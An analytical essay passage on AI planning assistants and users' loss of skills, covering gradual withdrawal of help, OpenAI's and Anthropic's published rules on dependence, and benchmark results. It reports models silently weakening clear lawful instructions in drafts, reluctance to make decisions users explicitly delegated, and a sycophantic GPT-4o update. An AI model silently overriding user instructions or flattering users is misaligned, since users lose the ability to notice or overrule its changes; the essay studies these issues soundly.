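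For planning assistants, the need to check is probably the most important of the three. Even an assistant that never goes offline can cancel the wrong meeting, and a user who can't tell a good weekly plan from a bad one won't know to stop it. If the user doesn't need to check, because mistakes do little harm or someone else catches them, the case for keeping planning skills is much weaker.

Age and experience complicate all three questions. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. The child can't sensibly endorse that loss, because they don't yet know what algebra is for. Similarly, someone who has never had to plan a week might struggle to run a project or judge how long a promise will take to keep, though the trials described here did not test this.

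### Withdrawing help as skill grows

If a person does want to keep or acquire a skill, the agent could help less as they improve. Human teachers often do this. Liu and colleagues contrast a good mentor, who adjusts the type and amount of help, with AI systems that answer everything immediately. A calendar assistant might start by planning the whole week, later leave two meetings for the user to place, then give only hints, and finally comment on a plan the user made alone.

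To decide when to move on, the assistant needs evidence of what the user can do without it. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the user has learned to plan around fixed commitments. Someone who has learned this succeeds alone 90% of the time, and someone who hasn't succeeds 30% of the time. After one unaided success, the probability that the user has learned it rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%

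If the probability that the user no longer needs help starts at 40%, it rises to 86% after two successes without help and 95% after three. But if the user succeeds with the assistant's help, and that help lets almost anyone succeed, the probability stays at 40% no matter how many weeks go well. An assistant that never withholds help will therefore never find out that the user no longer needs it.

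Withholding help means letting the user make some mistakes. The assistant could limit the damage by testing the user on decisions where little is at stake, such as when to schedule a dental check-up, or by asking for the user's own choice before showing its suggestion. But someone who can schedule a check-up may still struggle with a week of client meetings, and asking the user where a meeting should go doesn't test whether they would notice on their own that it needs moving.

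The assistant would also have to know which parts of the work the user did. Fan suggests separating planning, producing the work, monitoring it, checking it and correcting it. Clicks and edits are only rough evidence of who did the thinking, because a user who writes every entry by hand may be copying the assistant's plan, while one who never touches the calendar may have checked each change carefully. The assistant would need to test the user again after a gap, because a skill may be gone a month later. It would also need to test them on new kinds of week, because they may have memorised one arrangement.

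Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone. The research would also randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. Without the link to these tests, a company with millions of conversations can see that people are getting more done, but not whether they are learning.

Trials show that the form of help matters, but they compared different kinds of help and did not test gradual withdrawal. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation. In another trial, which followed 329 students over a semester, those who got only reflection questions were much less likely to revise their work than those who got direct instructions, and a combination of the two worked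 best. An agent that withdraws too quickly could therefore leave a beginner with questions they don't know how to use.

For someone who is already skilled, the aim would be regular practice, but it is unclear how much is enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between help and no help was not enough to prevent it.

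Gradually withdrawing help also makes a planning agent more intrusive, because it has to observe the user more closely to track what they can do alone, and tests they didn't ask for take their attention. A user who wants the week planned by Sunday evening may not want a lesson. The agent can't infer from the calendar which skills the user wants to keep, so it would have to ask. The user may well want to stay practiced at scheduling client meetings but not dental check-ups.

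## How general AI assistants are told to treat dependence

An assistant that plans one user's week can ask which skills they want to keep, but the company that trains it has to choose a default for everyone, including schoolchildren, experts with no time to spare, and people who want to delegate every decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on dependence that they want their models to follow.

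### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI announced the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The company organised it around five values, two of which matter most here. Faithfulness to human intent means working out what people are trying to achieve instead of following their words literally. Human agency, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

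A user's request for a finished plan can conflict with their wish to stay good at planning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's rule for such cases. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to develop, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together. But it should not turn a request for help into a lesson the user doesn't want.

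In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Placing the order immediately would break the rules by ignoring the earlier request, and refusing outright would break them by giving that request too much weight.

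OpenAI does not want GPT to go much further than this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

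Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a more general test: reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. The constitution also addresses the agent's dependence on the person. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question while continuing other work. The best time to stop for confirmation is just before an action that could do lasting damage.

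Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. On dependence, the practical difference is smaller than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI also wants GPT to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. But OpenAI's rule about skills applies to skills the user has named, whereas Claude may act on its inference that a user wants to learn. Claude could therefore help someone who hasn't said they want to learn, but it could also more easily misjudge what they want.

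### Three requests

Suppose a student asks for a finished study plan for next month's exams. Under either set of rules, the assistant should normally write it. The student may only want to learn chemistry, and a ready-made plan leaves more time for that. If the student said last week that they wanted to get better at organising their work, GPT should mention this and offer to make the plan together. Claude could make the same offer without such a statement, for example if the student had described missing every deadline they set for themselves. The rules don't specify how much such evidence is enough. A student who asks for a tenth plan in ten weeks may be losing a skill they will need, or may have found a sensible way to save time.

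An experienced project manager who wants a routine schedule is an easier case. The assistant should produce the schedule without adding a lesson in scheduling, because OpenAI tells GPT to avoid lessons of that kind. Anything it does raise should concern the schedule itself. For example, if the only workable version makes a colleague work three weekends in a row, the assistant may need the manager's explicit permission under the Spec's rule on side effects, which covers unusually bad effects on other people. The manager could still get out of practice over several years, but if they have never named scheduling as a skill they want to keep, GPT has no reason under OpenAI's rule about skills to bring it up.

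The rules are much less helpful when a user tells the assistant to make all their choices from now on. This request is a choice about the user's own life, which both companies want their models to respect, and it seems to easily cover decisions such as what to cook or when to see the dentist. But OpenAI requires explicit and specific permission before GPT imposes a large burden that the user's request does not obviously imply, and "decide everything" is explicit but not specific. Users can also set this rule aside with a clear instruction, and this user may think they have just done so.

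Asking what the user would endorse on reflection doesn't settle it either. A user may sincerely endorse the arrangement in January, but by June have lost track of what the assistant has decided and be unable to judge. The Spec's distinction between a prediction and a decision suggests that GPT should keep bringing large choices back to the user, which means refusing part of what they asked for. Neither company has specified how large a choice must be before the assistant should bring it back, or how long such a general permission lasts.

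Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The lava cake example arguably has this fault, since one quick question resolves it. A harder case is a user who has handed over every decision and so has asked not to get such questions.

### The paternalism objection

Some people will object to any rule that makes an assistant consider what its help does to the user. The argument runs as follows:

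1. Adults may hand over their own work to others, even if they lose the ability to do it.
2. An assistant can't know which skills a particular user values.
3. If it holds back help to protect a skill, it puts a guess about the user's values in place of what they asked for.
4. It should therefore do what the user asks.

The first premise is right in most cases, though not for children, for work whose failure would hurt someone else, or for users who don't realise what they are giving up. One person's choices can also conflict. The user who wants the lava cake had earlier asked GPT to prevent it, and made both choices as an adult.

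The second premise is true when the assistant and the user first meet, but the assistant can ask. Suppose a question costs the user 3, as in the earlier calculation about the client meeting, and there is a 20% chance that the user wants to stay good at planning. For such a user, let planning together be worth 1 more per week than receiving a finished plan. Over 50 weeks, the assistant's options compare as follows:

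| What the assistant does | Expected gain over never asking |
|---|---|
| Asks once and remembers the answer | 0.2 × 50 − 3 = 7 |
| Asks every three months | 0.2 × 50 − 4 × 3 = −2 |
| Asks every week | 0.2 × 50 − 50 × 3 = −140 |

Asking once is worthwhile if the user will request more than 15 plans. For a student who wants only one, the expected gain is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8, so the assistant should write the plan without asking. With these numbers, asking again every three months would be worthwhile only if users often changed their minds.

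The third premise is about holding back help, but an assistant can protect a person's skill without doing that. It can write the whole plan and add one line offering to work through the next one together. The offer still takes some attention, and its wording can put pressure on people. If the assistant asks whether they care about their own abilities, almost everyone will say yes, but they may regret that answer when they are in a hurry.

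The objection is therefore strong against an assistant that gives hints to an adult who asked for a plan, but weak against one that asks once and then follows the answer. Remembering that answer still has risks. The user may have clicked "just do it" as carelessly as people click on permission prompts, and an assistant that remembers more about someone also intrudes more on their privacy. OpenAI wants GPT to carry earlier preferences forward so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and to keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. Under that rule, GPT should not treat a user who ignored the question as having said that they don't care about planning.

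### Tests of behaviour

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of the relevant behaviour, predates the current rules. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and it tested 20 leading models of the time on six kinds of behaviour that it treats as supporting agency.

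For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the 2,000 best, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages, and used the most typical message from each group. OpenAI's o3 then marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault, with a minimum score of zero. When a user wanted to learn, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for not asking guiding questions.

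| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
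| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 41.6% |

A single serious fault could remove most of a reply's points, so these scores don't show the share of acceptable replies. Still, users in the learning test had asked for help working out the answer themselves, and the typical reply explained everything and then gave the answer. The paternalism objection can't excuse this, because the models were ignoring what users had asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to answer questions, where the goal is to state the correct answer.

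The test of important decisions is more open to the objection. The simulated users give a reason, such as stress, for wanting the assistant to decide, and say they will act on its choice. A model loses points for doing as they ask. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%, so on this measure Claude was much more reluctant to make important decisions for users. Someone who accepts the first premise above would see this as much less willingness to respect an adult's wishes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores.

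468 people also marked 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between o3's marks and the average human mark was 0.58. It was good for important decisions, at 0.72, but only 0.29 for learning. The human markers didn't agree well with one another either. People evidently have different ideas about what it means to encourage learning, so a developer who trained a model to score well on this test could annoy many of the people the model was meant to help.

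Claude models scored best overall but worst on value manipulation, where they averaged 23.3%. In that test, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and the models lost points for steering them back towards money. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found something similar in office work. It tested 15 current models on 145 clear and lawful instructions, such as to draft agreed payment terms or write a staff policy. The models could propose changes, but only separately from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

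Some of those changes may have been improvements. Softening a harsh staff policy may protect the staff, for example, but the measure counts it like any other change. Even a good change takes a decision away from users if they don't notice it, because they can't overrule it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning about models that substitute their own judgment, or with Anthropic's wish that Claude respect people's autonomy. It also shows that a model can make decisions unasked even if it is cautious about making them when a user asks it to.

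Other tests measure only when models ask questions. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models answered 58.0% to 98.8% of them as if nothing were wrong, and an instruction to seek clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini. Newer models seem to follow such instructions much better. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people might delegate, GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of the requirements about when to ask and when to proceed. If a user's remembered answer works like such an instruction, the best current models should be able to act on it.

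Models still differ in what they do by default. Across all the models in *MultiVerse*, instructions about asking were among the most often broken. In tasks that allowed a longer conversation, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply from the user. Some of those attempts succeeded, and in those the agent may not have needed to ask.

### Whether companies profit from dependence

A company may also have a financial reason to prefer users who can't manage without its product. In a hypothetical example, a subscription brings in $20 a month and an ordinary user's requests cost the company $5 in computing, leaving a profit of $15. If 10% of ordinary users cancel each month, they stay for ten months on average and yield $150 each. A dependent user who makes twice as many requests yields only $10 a month, but may stay much longer. If 4% of dependent users cancel each month, they stay for 25 months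 on average and yield $250 each. If 8% cancel, they stay for 12.5 months and yield $125, which is less than an ordinary user does. The incentive is simpler when customers pay for each use, because every extra request is profitable as long as its price exceeds its cost.

Sturgeon and colleagues point to a precedent in social media, where companies tuned feeds to hold attention and led people to scroll for longer than they intended. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts a chatbot case from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Flattery may well keep users coming back, but the case shows only that a published rule did not prevent the behaviour, which OpenAI could have caused by accident. Flattery is also different from dependence, since a user can enjoy praise for a weekly plan they made alone.

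The low scores for encouraging learning could also have arisen without a commercial motive, because a model that has learned to give correct answers will tend to give them even to someone who asked for a hint.

Companies also have reasons to limit dependence. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, which can result when dependence harms users. In the same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its aims in sensitive conversations. That figure covers mental distress in general, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement concerned reliance. None of this work addressed the slower loss of practical skills such as planning, which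 is less likely to lead to lawsuits or bad publicity.

Competition doesn't seem to push every developer the same way. In HumanAgencyBench, all six Anthropic models were among the top eight for maintaining social boundaries, and three of them scored around 90%. Google's scores fell from 58.3% for Gemini 2 Flash to 21.0% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic sells its models in the same market as the other developers, so commercial pressure can't fully determine how a model treats users who want a closer relationship with it. The benchmark didn't measure how this behaviour affected either company's profits.

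Customers can also reward help that protects a skill, if they can recognise it. In the Turkish school trial, students using the tutor that gave hints avoided the drop in exam results and scored better in practice than those using the ordinary chatbot. A school could have chosen that tutor on the practice scores alone, but someone buying a planning assistant for personal use has no such scores to compare.
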